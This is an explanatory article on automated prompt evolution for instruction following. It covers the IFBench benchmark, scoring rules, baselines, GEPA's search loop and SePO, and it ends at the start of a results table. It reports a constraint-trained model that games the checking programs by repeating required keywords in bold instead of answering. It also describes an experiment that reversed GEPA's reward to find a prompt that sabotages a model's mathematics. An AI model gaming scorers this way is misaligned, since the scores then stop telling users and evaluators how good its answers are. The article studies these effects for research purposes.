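# Evolved system prompts for instruction following and how they compare with a plain baseline

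## Instruction following, how it is scored, and what counts as a plain baseline

A system prompt is text that a developer places before each user's request to tell a language model how to behave. It may be one sentence, such as "Respond to the request.", or several pages of rules. People usually write system prompts by hand and adjust them by trial and error. Prompt evolution automates this process. A language model rewrites the prompt, a program scores each version on example requests, and the search keeps the versions that score well and builds on them. Later work on prompt evolution usually compares its results with those of GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a method from 2025.

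Whether an evolved system prompt is better than a plain one depends a good deal on the scoring method and on which plain prompt is used for comparison. Published gains are hard to interpret without knowing both.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including the system prompt. Changing the system prompt therefore changes which answers are likely, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that turn the text into probabilities. For example, a model may be able to draft an answer, count the words and trim the draft, but do so only when its input makes that likely. Presumably, a prompt can make a model use an ability more often but can't supply one that the weights lack.

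Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, a study of when prompt search succeeds and when it fails, write the aim of the search as

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x', x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x'$ is the system prompt, $x$ is a user's request from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is the answer from the task model $\pi$, which is given the system prompt and whose weights stay frozen. The reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The best system prompt is therefore the one with the highest average reward over requests and the model's randomly sampled answers.

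Nobody can compute that average over every possible request, so a search estimates it from dozens or hundreds of examples. This is why researchers divide their examples into three sets. The training set holds the requests whose answers and scores go back to the model that rewrites the prompt. The validation set (called the calibration set or the Pareto set in some papers) is for choosing among candidates, the versions of the prompt that the search has produced. Researchers keep the test set out of the search and score it only at the end.

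Training scores mislead because the rewriting model sees the training requests and may write rules that fit only those requests. Validation scores mislead even when no line of the prompt refers to a validation example, because the highest of many scores tends to reflect lucky sampling error as well as merit. The test score avoids both problems as long as nobody uses it to adjust the search.

### Constraints that a program can check

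The benchmarks in this area measure precise instruction following, which is narrower than instruction following in general. The user adds a constraint to an ordinary request, such as "Use fewer than 100 words", and a program can check whether the answer meets it. A constraint like "Make it charming" doesn't qualify because somebody has to judge it.

The benchmark that made this approach standard was IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. It has 25 constraint templates, each with a short Python function to check it. By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80%, so it had little left to measure. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argued that most models had overfitted to those 25 templates, and introduced IFBench to test this. IFBench keeps the same task and style of scoring but uses 58 new constraints.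 Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench, while leading models of the day such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed below 50% on IFBench. Overfitting may not account for the whole drop, because Pyatkin and colleagues also set out to include constraints that were hard in themselves.

The 58 constraints fall into seven groups: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. Many are templates, such as "Include exactly {N} numbers in the response", with N replaced by a specific number in each test request. Others are fixed. One is "No two consecutive words can share the same first letter", which rules out pairs like "the table" anywhere in the answer, and another requires twice as many statements as questions. The custom group consists of complete tasks, such as counting from 10 to 50 and printing only the multiples of 7.

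Some of the constraints came from people who had tried them on chatbots, and Pyatkin and colleagues wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those for which they could write a checking function. Outside the custom group, they then attached one or two constraints to a real request from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, using conversations that the public release of WildChat had left out. Human annotators went through every pairing to make sure that the constraint made sense for the request. The result is 300 test prompts. There is also a multi-turn version, in which the model first sees the request with an answer to it, and then has to rewrite that answer to fit the constraint, but the scores that people quote are normally for the single-turn one. (A different benchmark has the same name: the IFBench in *VerIF* (2025),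 a paper on reinforcement learning for instruction following, is a test of methods for verifying answers.)

Scoring by program takes little compute and gives the same result every time, which suits a search that has to score thousands of answers. But it makes the test somewhat artificial. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints in real use can't be checked easily, and that theirs can seem contrived.

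### Scoring an answer by hand

This invented IFBench-style request has two constraints: "How should I store fresh basil? The response must contain between 15 and 25 words. Include exactly 2 numbers in the response." A model might answer: "Trim the stems and stand them in water at room temperature. Cover the leaves loosely and change the water every 2 days."

The answer has 22 words, so it meets the first constraint, but it contains one number, so it fails the second. Its score is one half if scoring uses the share of constraints satisfied, and zero if every constraint must be satisfied.

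Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, give both measures names and formulas. For $N$ answers, where $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the set of constraints on answer $t$ and $C_t$ is the subset that the answer meets, the constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) and the instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) are

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{|C_t|}{|\mathcal{I}_t|} \qquad\qquad \text{ISR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(|C_t| = |\mathcal{I}_t|\big)$$

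where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The distance between the two can be large. On EvolIF, the benchmark of long conversations that Jia and colleagues built, GPT-5 met 88.6% of constraints but met all of them in only 72.9% of its turns. For Mistral-Large-3 the figures were 68.3% and 49.7%.

Which of two prompts scores higher can depend on whether the measure counts constraints met or requests fully satisfied. For example, a test might have ten requests with two constraints each. Under prompt A, the model misses four constraints, all on different requests, so it meets 16 of 20 constraints (80%) and fully satisfies six requests. Under prompt B, it misses five constraints, but four of them fall in pairs on the same two requests, so it meets 15 of 20 constraints (75%) and fully satisfies seven requests.

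IFBench scores normally follow the all-or-nothing rule. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*, a page of item-by-item results, counts a prompt as passed only if the answer satisfies every constraint, and Gao and colleagues use the same rule to reward their search. The two measures differ less on IFBench than on EvolIF because an IFBench prompt has at most two constraints, and the measures are identical when there is only one.

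The second choice is between strict and loose scoring. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions with the first or last line removed and with certain formatting marks, such as asterisks, taken out, and accepts the answer if any version passes. Suppose the model had given a better reply about the basil: "Trim the stems, stand them in 3 centimetres of water, and cover the leaves loosely. Change the water every 2 days." That reply has 21 words and two numbers, so it meets both constraints. If the model had added the line "Sure, here are my 2 top tips!" above it, the answer would have 28 words and three numbers. It would fail both constraints under strict scoring but pass both under loose scoring, because the version without the first line meets them.

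This matters for prompt evolution because a system prompt can suppress habits such as a friendly opening line. A search could find the rule "Begin with the answer itself", which might raise the score considerably under strict scoring but hardly at all under loose scoring. The gain in one mode therefore doesn't predict the gain in the other.

Neither mode measures whether the answer is good. Pyatkin and colleagues show what can happen when a model learns only to satisfy the checking programs. One request asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and its constraints included a minimum of 972 words, several required keywords, and at least six highlighted passages. The model just repeated the required keywords in bold. That model had been trained on constraints, but a system prompt could also push a model somewhat toward this behavior, and the IFBench score would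 not show it. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade answers against the requests with the constraints removed. It gave higher grades to the model as it was before constraint training, although that version satisfied fewer constraints.

### The training data, and two meanings of held-out

The training method is IF-RLVR, which applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to instruction following. The model writes several answers to each request, the checking functions score them, and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same request. Prompt evolution also uses scores from these functions but changes the prompt instead of the weights, so GRPO is the natural method to compare it with.

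For this training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with the 25 from IFEval. They took ordinary requests from a public collection of training examples and added one to six constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid impossible combinations. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts. Training a version of Tülu 3 on these data raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

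The IF-RLVR data can also be used to train a prompt search without using the test set. Gao and colleagues trained on 64 of these requests and then scored the resulting system prompts on IFBench. In principle, their search used none of the test constraints.

That is a stronger separation than many experiments have. In the weaker sense of "held-out", the test requests are new but the kinds of constraint are familiar. For example, the search has seen "at most 30 sentences" attached to a question about tax, and the test has "at most 10 sentences" attached to a question about volcanoes. In the stronger sense, the kinds of constraint are new too. If a researcher shuffles one dataset and splits it into three parts, the test set is held-out only in the weaker sense, because every part will contain much the same constraints.

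A system prompt might include the instruction "If the request limits the number of sentences, number them in a draft, then remove the numbers." This could help with every future request that has such a limit, but it is useless for a request about alliteration. A prompt with the instruction "List the requirements, then check the draft against each" could in principle help with any request. Both prompts score well on a test with familiar constraints, so such a test cannot distinguish them.

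Pyatkin and colleagues found some evidence that training on one kind of constraint mainly improves performance on that kind, though they changed models' weights, not their prompts. They trained models on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the IFEval ones. The IFEval score was highest with the full set, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many IFEval constraints were included.

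Another experiment tested an intermediate case, with familiar constraints but unfamiliar values. For example, the limit on the number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training but between 1 and 20 in the test. Models trained this way scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as those trained on the test range alone, and often better. It is less clear whether prompts have the same weakness. I expect less of a problem unless the search has written particular numbers into the prompt, because a rule about "the limit in the request" applies to 10 sentences as well as to 30.

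The IF-RLVR data and IFBench also overlap slightly. Both published lists contain, in nearly identical wording, an instruction to place a given keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence. IFTrain has a constraint to include a palindrome, and IFBench has one to include at least ten. IFTrain has the model copy a span of text by character positions, and IFBench by word positions. Most of the 58 test constraints have no such close counterpart, so IFBench is still a much better test of new kinds of constraint than a shuffled dataset. But a small part of any gain on it could come from constraints that resemble the training ones.

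### Standings in late 2026

IFBench was hard for every leading model in July 2025 but no longer is. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, ranked Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard in late November 2026, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9% each, a difference of about one question.

Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its main index of model ability in June, saying the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. The order of the top models on IFBench looks odd beside other measures. MiniMax-M3, joint second on IFBench, scored 44 on the main index in June, when Claude Fable 5 led with 60.

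Smaller open models have more room to improve. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (November 2026), a paper on automated training, reports 66.7% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 59.2% for its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so a newer version does not always score higher. The untuned base model of the Qwen3.5 version scored 46.1%. Gao and colleagues used an even smaller task model, with four billion parameters. A prompt that raises such a model's score by several points may help a model that already scores 83% much less.

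Scores from different evaluators are not always directly comparable, because their test sets can differ. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 294 questions, five answers to each, and loose scoring under the all-or-nothing rule. Liquid AI's test description, *ifbench latest*, also specifies five answers and loose scoring, but uses the full 300 prompts. The six-prompt difference can move a score by at most two points, which is small compared with the differences between models, but not compared with the gains that often separate prompt optimizers. The safe comparison is between two prompts on the same model, with the same test questions and checker.

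### Five plain baselines

The plain baseline is the unoptimised prompt against which researchers measure the evolved one. Several quite different things can fill the role.

| Baseline | What the task model receives | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | The user's request alone | The evolved prompt is better than nothing |
| One-line seed prompt | A minimal line such as "Respond to the request.", from which the search starts | The search improved on its own starting point |
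| Zero-shot prompt | A clear statement of the task, without worked examples | The search found something that a clear statement of the task leaves out |
| Hand-written prompt | Instructions from a person who knows the task | The search can match or better that person's work |
| Single prompt written by a model, without search | A model's first draft from a description of the task | Scoring and rewriting added something to the first draft |

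On IFBench, the seed prompt "Respond to the request." is a particularly weak baseline because the user's request already states the constraint and the prompt adds almost no information. Someone could write a more specific zero-shot prompt in half a minute, such as "Satisfy every constraint in the request exactly, and check each one before you answer." If a search produces a page of advice that amounts to this sentence, its gain over the seed prompt is real, but the search was unnecessary. Only a comparison with the handwritten sentence would show this.

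The last row of the table matters most for judging the search rather than the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 40% with the seed prompt, 46% with a prompt that another model wrote in one attempt, and 47% with the evolved prompt. A paper could truthfully report a seven-point gain from prompt evolution, even though a single query to the other model would have gained six of those points.

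A single draft is an unreliable baseline, however, because drafts vary in quality. Gao and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 16 system prompts before any optimisation, and collected 128 answers to each training request under each prompt. On the instruction-following requests, the differences in success between prompts were larger than the random variation between answers under a single prompt. On competition mathematics they were smaller. The instruction-following result is encouraging for prompt evolution, because a search has better prompts to find, but it also means that a single draft could be good or bad. Averaging over several drafts would give a fairer baseline. Keeping the best of the 16 by validation score would be fairer still to drafting without evolution, but that is already a simple search, with the same risk of picking a prompt that scored well by luck.

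Hand-written prompts also vary in quality with the writer's skill and patience, so beating one means little unless the paper includes the prompt's text.

A small experiment by Jia and colleagues suggests that whether "no system prompt" is the weakest of the five depends on the model. They used EvolIF, in which a simulated user changes topics and constraints from turn to turn, and the conversation ends when the model has failed three turns in a row. The standard set-up includes a system prompt that explains the task. Jia and colleagues ran three models on 50 randomly chosen conversations, with and without that prompt. Their main measure, robustness, is the share of turns in which the model met every constraint, calculated for each conversation and then averaged.

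| Model | Robustness with system prompt | Robustness without | Change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 61.49% | 52.22% | −9.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.27% | 43.27% | −3.00 |
| Llama-4 | 35.65% | 37.54% | +1.89 |

Gemini-3-pro, the strongest of the three, lost the most. Its conversations became shorter, from an average of 15.6 turns to 11.0. This exaggerates the loss a little, because every conversation ends with three failed turns, which make up a larger share of a short conversation. Across all turns pooled, its rate of full success fell by 6.1 points. Llama-4 did slightly better with no system prompt.

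Jia and colleagues conclude that a general system prompt helps more capable models in particular, but three models are weak evidence of a trend. The Llama-4 result is also too small to rely on. With the system prompt, Llama-4 scored 35.65% on these 50 conversations and 39.37% on the full set of 150, so the choice of conversations changed its score about twice as much as the prompt did. The drop for Gemini-3-pro is harder to dismiss. A system prompt probably helps more on EvolIF, where it explains a long game with changing rules, than on IFBench, where it precedes a single self-contained request. Still, the same prompt raised one model's score by several points and may have lowered another's. If an evolved prompt beats an empty one on a single task model, the gain may only show that the model does better with any system prompt. A second baseline containing some ordinary text would test this.

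## How an automated search rewrites a system prompt

A search can afford only a limited number of test runs. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, write the limit into the objective:

$$\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi),\,m)\,\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \#\text{rollouts}\le B$$

Here $\Phi$ is a pipeline that calls a language model one or more times, and $\Pi$ is the set of prompts in it. Each pair $(x,m)$ from the task distribution $\mathcal{T}$ consists of a request $x$ and the information $m$ needed to score the answer, such as the list of constraints. The metric $\mu$ scores the answer from 0 to 1. A rollout is one run of the pipeline on one example, including the scoring, and $B$ is the maximum number of rollouts allowed in the search. The general formula also lets the model's weights vary so that it covers GRPO, but GEPA changes only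 the prompts.

Agrawal and colleagues built a pipeline for IFBench that calls the model twice. The first call answers the request, and the second rewrites the answer to fit the constraints. The seed prompt for the first call is "Respond to the query", and the one for the second begins "Ensure the response is correct and adheres to the given constraints". Each candidate in the search is therefore a pair of prompts. The plain baseline also makes both calls, so it is more than a one-line prompt.

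The formula ignores the prompt's length. A two-page prompt that scores slightly higher than a single sentence counts as better, although the model must process two extra pages with every request. The budget also covers only part of the cost of the search. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026), a study of how to pick examples for GEPA, counts calls to the rewriting model separately from rollouts. According to *GEPA in depth*, a guide to the DSPy programming framework's version of GEPA, those calls often cost more than the evaluation when a strong model does the rewriting and a cheap one does the task. The total can still be small. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 in total on GEPA's runs on six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini.

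The formula also doesn't measure behavior on other tasks. A prompt that makes a model count its sentences carefully might make it stilted in ordinary conversation, and the search would not penalize this.

An automated search optimizes whatever score it is given, including a harmful one. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward so that GEPA searched for a prompt that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey and the Nile into the instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most of its responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

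### Methods before GEPA

In Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which Yongchao Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, a language model receives a few inputs with their correct outputs and suggests many instructions that could produce those outputs. A program then scores the suggestions on examples and keeps the best. In this basic form, the scores of early suggestions don't affect later ones.

OPRO, which Chengrun Yang and colleagues published in 2023, gives the rewriting model earlier prompts and their scores, then has it write a new prompt meant to score higher. The model can pick up patterns in what worked, but a score of 41% doesn't show which requests went wrong or why.

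In ProTeGi, by Reid Pryzant and colleagues (also 2023), a model reads a small batch of errors and writes a criticism of the prompt, and the search then edits the prompt to address that criticism. These criticisms are called "gradients", by analogy with the numerical gradients that show which way to adjust a model's weights, but the method doesn't compute any derivatives. The search carries several of the best prompts from each round into the next.

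EvoPrompt, by Qingyan Guo and colleagues, applies evolutionary algorithms to prompts. It keeps a population of prompts and uses a language model for crossover, which combines two parent prompts into a child, and for mutation, which alters one prompt. A language model can merge two paragraphs of advice into a third that still makes sense, whereas swapping words at random would mostly produce nonsense.

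Promptbreeder, by Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues, pairs each task prompt with a mutation prompt, which is the instruction for rewriting it, and evolves both. But Tao, Wu and Wong (2026) point out in *SePO* that a third instruction, for rewriting the mutation prompts, stays as humans wrote it.

MIPROv2, which grew out of work by Krista Opsahl-Ong and colleagues in 2024, searches over instructions and worked examples jointly. It first generates a list of possible instructions and a list of example sets for each prompt in the pipeline. In Agrawal and colleagues' setup, each list has 18 entries. If both prompts of the IFBench pipeline have their own lists, there are $18^4$, or about 105,000, combinations, which is far too many to test. MIPROv2 therefore fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose which combination to try next. Worked examples make prompts long, and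 GEPA's prompts, which consist mostly of instructions, were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's.

### GEPA's main loop

GEPA uses written feedback, as ProTeGi does, and keeps a population of prompts, as EvoPrompt does. Its main addition is the rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite.

The search begins by splitting the data into a feedback set for training and a Pareto set for validation. For IFBench, Agrawal and colleagues took 150 requests for feedback and 300 for validation from the IF-RLVR data, and kept 294 IFBench requests for the test. If the user doesn't supply a separate validation set, both DSPy and the GEPA project's own software (documented on GEPA's *optimize* page) reuse the training set for validation.

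GEPA scores the seed candidate on every validation request and puts it in the pool. It then starts each iteration by choosing a parent from the pool and one of the parent's prompts to rewrite. If there are two prompts, GEPA alternates between them. It also draws a minibatch from the feedback set, three requests by default.

The parent answers those three requests, and GEPA records the inputs, the outputs, any visible reasoning and the scoring results. The scoring function returns text as well as a number. On IFBench, the text lists the constraints the answer met and those it missed. This text goes word for word to the reflection model, which reads the results and writes the next version of the prompt. DSPy also accepts a scoring function that returns only a number, but the reflection model then receives little more than a line giving the score.

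The reflection model also gets a standing instruction to "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put this into the new prompt, along with any general strategy it finds in the answers. This makes sense when the task model lacks facts that the examples contain. On IFBench it has drawbacks as well as benefits, because the niche information in three training requests is mostly about constraints that the test set does not contain.

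The instruction also tends to produce long prompts. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (*When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, 2026) limited the reflection model's output to 2,000 tokens and found that test scores fell by an average of 3.46 points across four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B. They suggest that long rewrites carry useful information. On IFBench, however, the limit cut off 61 rewrites, and the search accepted none of them. Cutting a prompt off mid-sentence makes it worse regardless of its length, so the drop in scores is weak evidence that length itself helps.

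The child, a copy of the parent with one prompt replaced, then answers the same three requests. If its average score is higher than the parent's, it goes on to full validation. Otherwise, even if the scores tie, GEPA discards it. A failed attempt uses only six rollouts, while full validation on IFBench takes 300.

Three requests are very few, though. If the child were an exact copy of the parent and every answer had an even chance of passing, the child would still beat the parent about 34% of the time, because the model samples its answers at random. Chen and colleagues examined 458 children that had passed the gate in runs on two mathematics benchmarks and IFBench. On the full validation set, 233 of them beat their parent, 54 tied and 171 did worse. On IFBench alone, 45 of 90 did better. Many of these runs used modified versions of GEPA, but the share of children that beat their parent was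 not much higher with the default version, at 85 of 150. The correlation between the gain on the minibatch and the gain on full validation was only 0.08. The gate saves rollouts, but it is unclear how much it improves on letting every child through, because Chen and colleagues had no validation scores for children that failed it.

A child that passes the gate joins the pool regardless of its validation score. The loop repeats until the budget runs out, and GEPA then returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

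This process can be much shorter than the hundreds of generations that the word "evolution" may suggest. Agrawal and colleagues allowed 3,593 rollouts on IFBench. The seed candidate uses 300, and every child that reaches full validation uses at least 306, so the budget would cover only ten children even if every one passed the gate. The best candidate for Qwen3-8B appeared after 678 rollouts, so it must have been one of the first few.

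### Which candidate to rewrite next

Agrawal and colleagues found that the search tends to get stuck when it picks the candidate with the best average score as the parent. It finds one good prompt, then uses the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine it. Across four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, this rule produced about half the average gain of GEPA's own rule.

Under that rule, GEPA finds the best score on each validation request and notes which candidates achieved it. It then removes a candidate if another scores at least as well on every request and better on at least one, which is called dominating it. GEPA samples the parent from the survivors, with probability proportional to the number of requests on which each has the best score, including ties. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form a Pareto frontier, which gives GEPA the second half of its name.

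Here is an invented case with three candidates and four validation requests, where an answer either passes or fails.

| Candidate | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Average | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | pass | pass | fail | fail | 50% | 0 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | pass | 75% | 3/5 |
| C | fail | pass | pass | fail | 50% | 2/5 |

B matches A on the first three requests and beats it on the fourth, so B dominates A, and the search drops A. B doesn't dominate C, because only C passes request 3. B has or shares the best score on three requests (1, 2 and 4), and C does on two (2 and 3), so the search rewrites B with probability 3/5, or 60%, and C with probability 2/5, or 40%.

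A and C have the same average, but C has a two-in-five chance of being chosen for rewriting and A has none. This is because C's prompt may contain advice that solves request 3, and a rewrite could keep that advice while repairing the rest. If the search stopped here, it would still return B. According to DSPy's guide, the search uses the frontier to explore and the average to make the final choice.

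The rule has two weaknesses on a benchmark like IFBench. First, C might have passed request 3 by luck, and one lucky pass is enough for a poor prompt to survive. Second, when every candidate fails a request, they all tie for the best score, zero, and the published algorithm credits each of them. Adding six such requests to the table would give B nine places and C eight, so their chances would be 53% and 47%. If most requests are too hard or too easy for every candidate, the choice among the survivors is close to random.

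Sources describe the pruning slightly differently. Agrawal and colleagues write that GEPA removes dominated candidates. Chen and colleagues use the word "redundant" instead, and *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a comparison of methods for evolving AI agents, uses the phrase "redundant coverage". A candidate could be redundant without being dominated. For example, if a fourth candidate passed only requests 1 and 3, B and C together would cover both requests, but neither would pass both on its own. Either rule would remove A from the table above.

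### One iteration on an invented request

In this simplified example, the pipeline has one prompt, the seed "Respond to the request." The requests, answers and scores are made up.

One of the three requests in the minibatch is "Explain how a canal lock works. Answer in exactly 3 sentences. Do not use any commas." With the seed prompt, the task model answers: "A canal lock lifts or lowers boats between two levels. The boat enters a chamber and the gates close behind it. Water flows in or out until the levels match. The front gates then open and the boat leaves."

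The answer has four sentences and no commas. The checker reports that it met "Do not use any commas" but missed "Answer in exactly 3 sentences", and scores it 0. The feedback doesn't include the number of sentences, so the reflection model has to count them. Of the other two answers in the minibatch, one passes and one fails because it lacks a required keyword, so the parent's total is 1 out of 3.

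The reflection model reads all three cases and writes a new prompt:

> Respond to the request. First identify every requirement on the form of the answer, such as an exact number of sentences, required words or forbidden punctuation. If the request sets a number of sentences, decide on one point for each sentence and write no others. Make sure that every required word appears. Give only the answer.

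With this prompt, the task model answers the canal question again: "A canal lock lifts or lowers boats between two levels. The boat enters a chamber and the gates close behind it. Water then flows in or out until the levels match and the front gates open." This answer passes because it has three sentences and no commas. The answer that passed before still passes, and the one with the missing keyword still fails. The child's total is 2 out of 3, which beats the parent, so GEPA runs it on the 300 validation requests. If the seed prompt passed 108 of those and the child passes 117, the child has the higher average (39% against 36%) and would be the final choice unless the search found a better prompt.

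The reflection model might instead have written "Always answer in exactly three sentences and never use commas." That prompt would also fix the canal answer, and it could pass the gate with the same total of 2. But it would do badly on full validation, because the requests there vary and most set some other length or none. The validation set offers less protection against the rule about one point for each sentence, because its requests contain the same kinds of constraint as the training requests.

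### Merging two candidates

GEPA can also make a child without the reflection model, by merging two candidates that have improved different parts of a pipeline. For example, if one descendant of the seed has a better prompt for answering and another has a better prompt for checking, the merged child takes both improved prompts.

The algorithm picks two candidates that share an ancestor, where neither descends from the other and both score at least as well as that ancestor. At least one prompt in the pipeline must have changed since the ancestor in only one of the two. The algorithm then builds a child prompt by prompt, using the changed version if a prompt changed in only one candidate and the higher-scoring candidate's version if it changed in both. According to Zhao and colleagues, GEPA accepts the child only if it also beats both parents on a sample of the validation requests.

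GEPA's merge cannot produce a new prompt when the pipeline contains a single system prompt. It never blends two texts, so the child could only be a copy of one of its parents. Merging matters for the published IFBench results because that pipeline has two prompts.

Even there, merging contributes little directly. Zhao and colleagues recorded how much each new candidate gained over its parent on the validation set, for five benchmarks and two models. On IFBench with Qwen3-8B, a rewrite by the reflection model added 3.9 points on average and a merge added 0.9. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a rewrite added 1.2 points and a merge lost 0.1. The comparison slightly disadvantages merging, because it starts from candidates that have already improved and have less left to gain. A merged candidate can also be a useful starting point for later rewrites.

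In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score but lowered Qwen3-8B's. They suspected that merging was badly timed for Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, since GEPA can start merging as soon as the first rewrite succeeds. Zhao and colleagues tested this by combining three rules for when to merge with three for handling a prompt that both parents had changed: keep the better version, join the two texts end to end, or have a model summarize both. For every model and benchmark pair, at least one of the nine combinations beat a search without merging.

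That is less impressive than it sounds, because Zhao and colleagues picked the winner by its test score, and the best of nine noisy results will often beat a single baseline by luck. When they repeated some of the Qwen3-8B searches with different random seeds, different combinations won. The failures were just as unstable. Joining the texts end to end lowered Qwen3-8B's IFBench score by at least 20 points in one run, which they attributed to an overlong and repetitive prompt, but their reruns of failures like this one scored within a few points of the baseline.

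They also tried to predict from the text alone which merges GEPA would accept, using 16 features that included the overlap between the prompts and a language model's ratings of their quality. The predictions were barely better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

Merging is off by default in the GEPA project's software and on by default in DSPy, so two people reporting GEPA results with default settings may have run different searches.

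### Evolving the rewriting prompt too

All of these methods except Promptbreeder use a fixed instruction to govern the rewriting. GEPA's request for niche information, for example, is the same in every iteration. SePO (Self-Evolving Prompt Optimization), which Tao and colleagues published in June 2026, optimizes the rewriting instruction as well.

Their argument is that the rewriting model is just another task model, whose task happens to be improving prompts. It has a system prompt of its own, $\tilde p$, and its performance can be scored. It receives a task prompt $p$ with a batch of results $E$, and returns a revised prompt $p'$. In simplified notation, the aim is

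$$\tilde p^{*}=\arg\max_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{acc}(p')-\text{acc}(p)\big],\qquad p'=\tilde A_{\tilde p}(p,E)$$

where $\tilde A_{\tilde p}$ is the rewriting model with system prompt $\tilde p$, and acc is the task model's accuracy. A good rewriting prompt is one that leads to large improvements in other prompts.

The search has two stages. In the first, which Tao and colleagues call pre-training, the rewriting model revises its own system prompt, and the search scores each version by how much it helps on a pool of tasks. In the second, the best version stays fixed and the rewriting model improves the prompt for one target task. The first stage has to run only once, and its result can be reused for many target tasks.

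Both stages use the same algorithm, which keeps an archive of prompts. Each stage runs for five generations with two children in each. The rewriting model sees 16 examples at a time, about half of them failures, so that it can tell what to preserve as well as what to fix. A child enters the archive if it scores at least as well as its parent, so ties are good enough, unlike at GEPA's gate. The probability of choosing archive member $a$ as a parent is

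$$\Pr(a)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{s_a-s_{\max}}{\tau}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{(1+c_a)^{0.4}}$$

where $s_a$ is its score, $s_{\max}$ is the highest score in the archive and $c_a$ is the number of children it already has. The temperature $\tau$ is two-thirds of the distance between the highest and lowest scores, or 0.05 if that is larger. With these settings, the worst prompt in the archive keeps at least 22% of the weight of the best one, before any adjustment for children. A prompt with three children has its weight cut to 57%. GEPA preserves variety by asking which requests a prompt solves, and SePO does it by giving low scorers and neglected prompts a chance.

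The rewriting prompt grew from a short description of the job into a page of principles. The final version warns against telling a task model to be concise or skip steps, making sweeping changes to a prompt that works, and adding rules that fit only particular test cases. It also includes oddly specific advice about zero-based and one-based indexing and Python's sorting functions. The task pool included programming problems, so the rewriting prompt, which should be general, seems to have partly overfitted to its training tasks.

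Tao and colleagues tested SePO on mathematics, visual puzzles, science questions, programming and Sudoku, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the task model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the rewriting model. Average accuracy rose from 71.89% with a hand-written prompt to 76.38%. Accuracy was 74.94% when they skipped the first stage and kept the original rewriting prompt. About two-thirds of the gain came from an ordinary prompt search, and evolving the rewriting prompt added the other 1.44 points. Without the archive, the search always rewrote the latest prompt and reached only 72.64%.

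Most of the benefit from the evolved rewriting prompt came on the visual puzzles, where it added 3.63 points, and the task pool contained puzzles of the same kind. Accuracy on Sudoku, which was not in the pool, rose from 96.95% to 99.90%, and Tao and colleagues argue from this that the skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks. The original rewriting prompt reached 99.95% on Sudoku, so this result is not evidence that evolving the prompt helps. None of the five tasks tests instruction following, and Tao and colleagues did not compare SePO with GEPA.

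## What the authors of prompt optimizers report

The GEPA, C-Evolve, LEVI and FAPO papers all report that their prompt optimizers beat the plain baseline on IFBench, with gains ranging from under 2 points to 68. These gains can't be compared directly because the papers use such different pipelines, scoring rules and baselines.

### GEPA's results on IFBench

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on the two-call pipeline and tested the result on 294 IFBench requests. The plain baseline is the same pipeline with its two seed prompts.

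GEPA was limited to roughly as many rollouts as MIPROv2 used, so neither method could score higher just by running longer. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts, compared with GEPA's 3,593.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Change from baseline | GPT-4.1 Mini | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline (seed prompts) | 36.90% | | 47.79% | |
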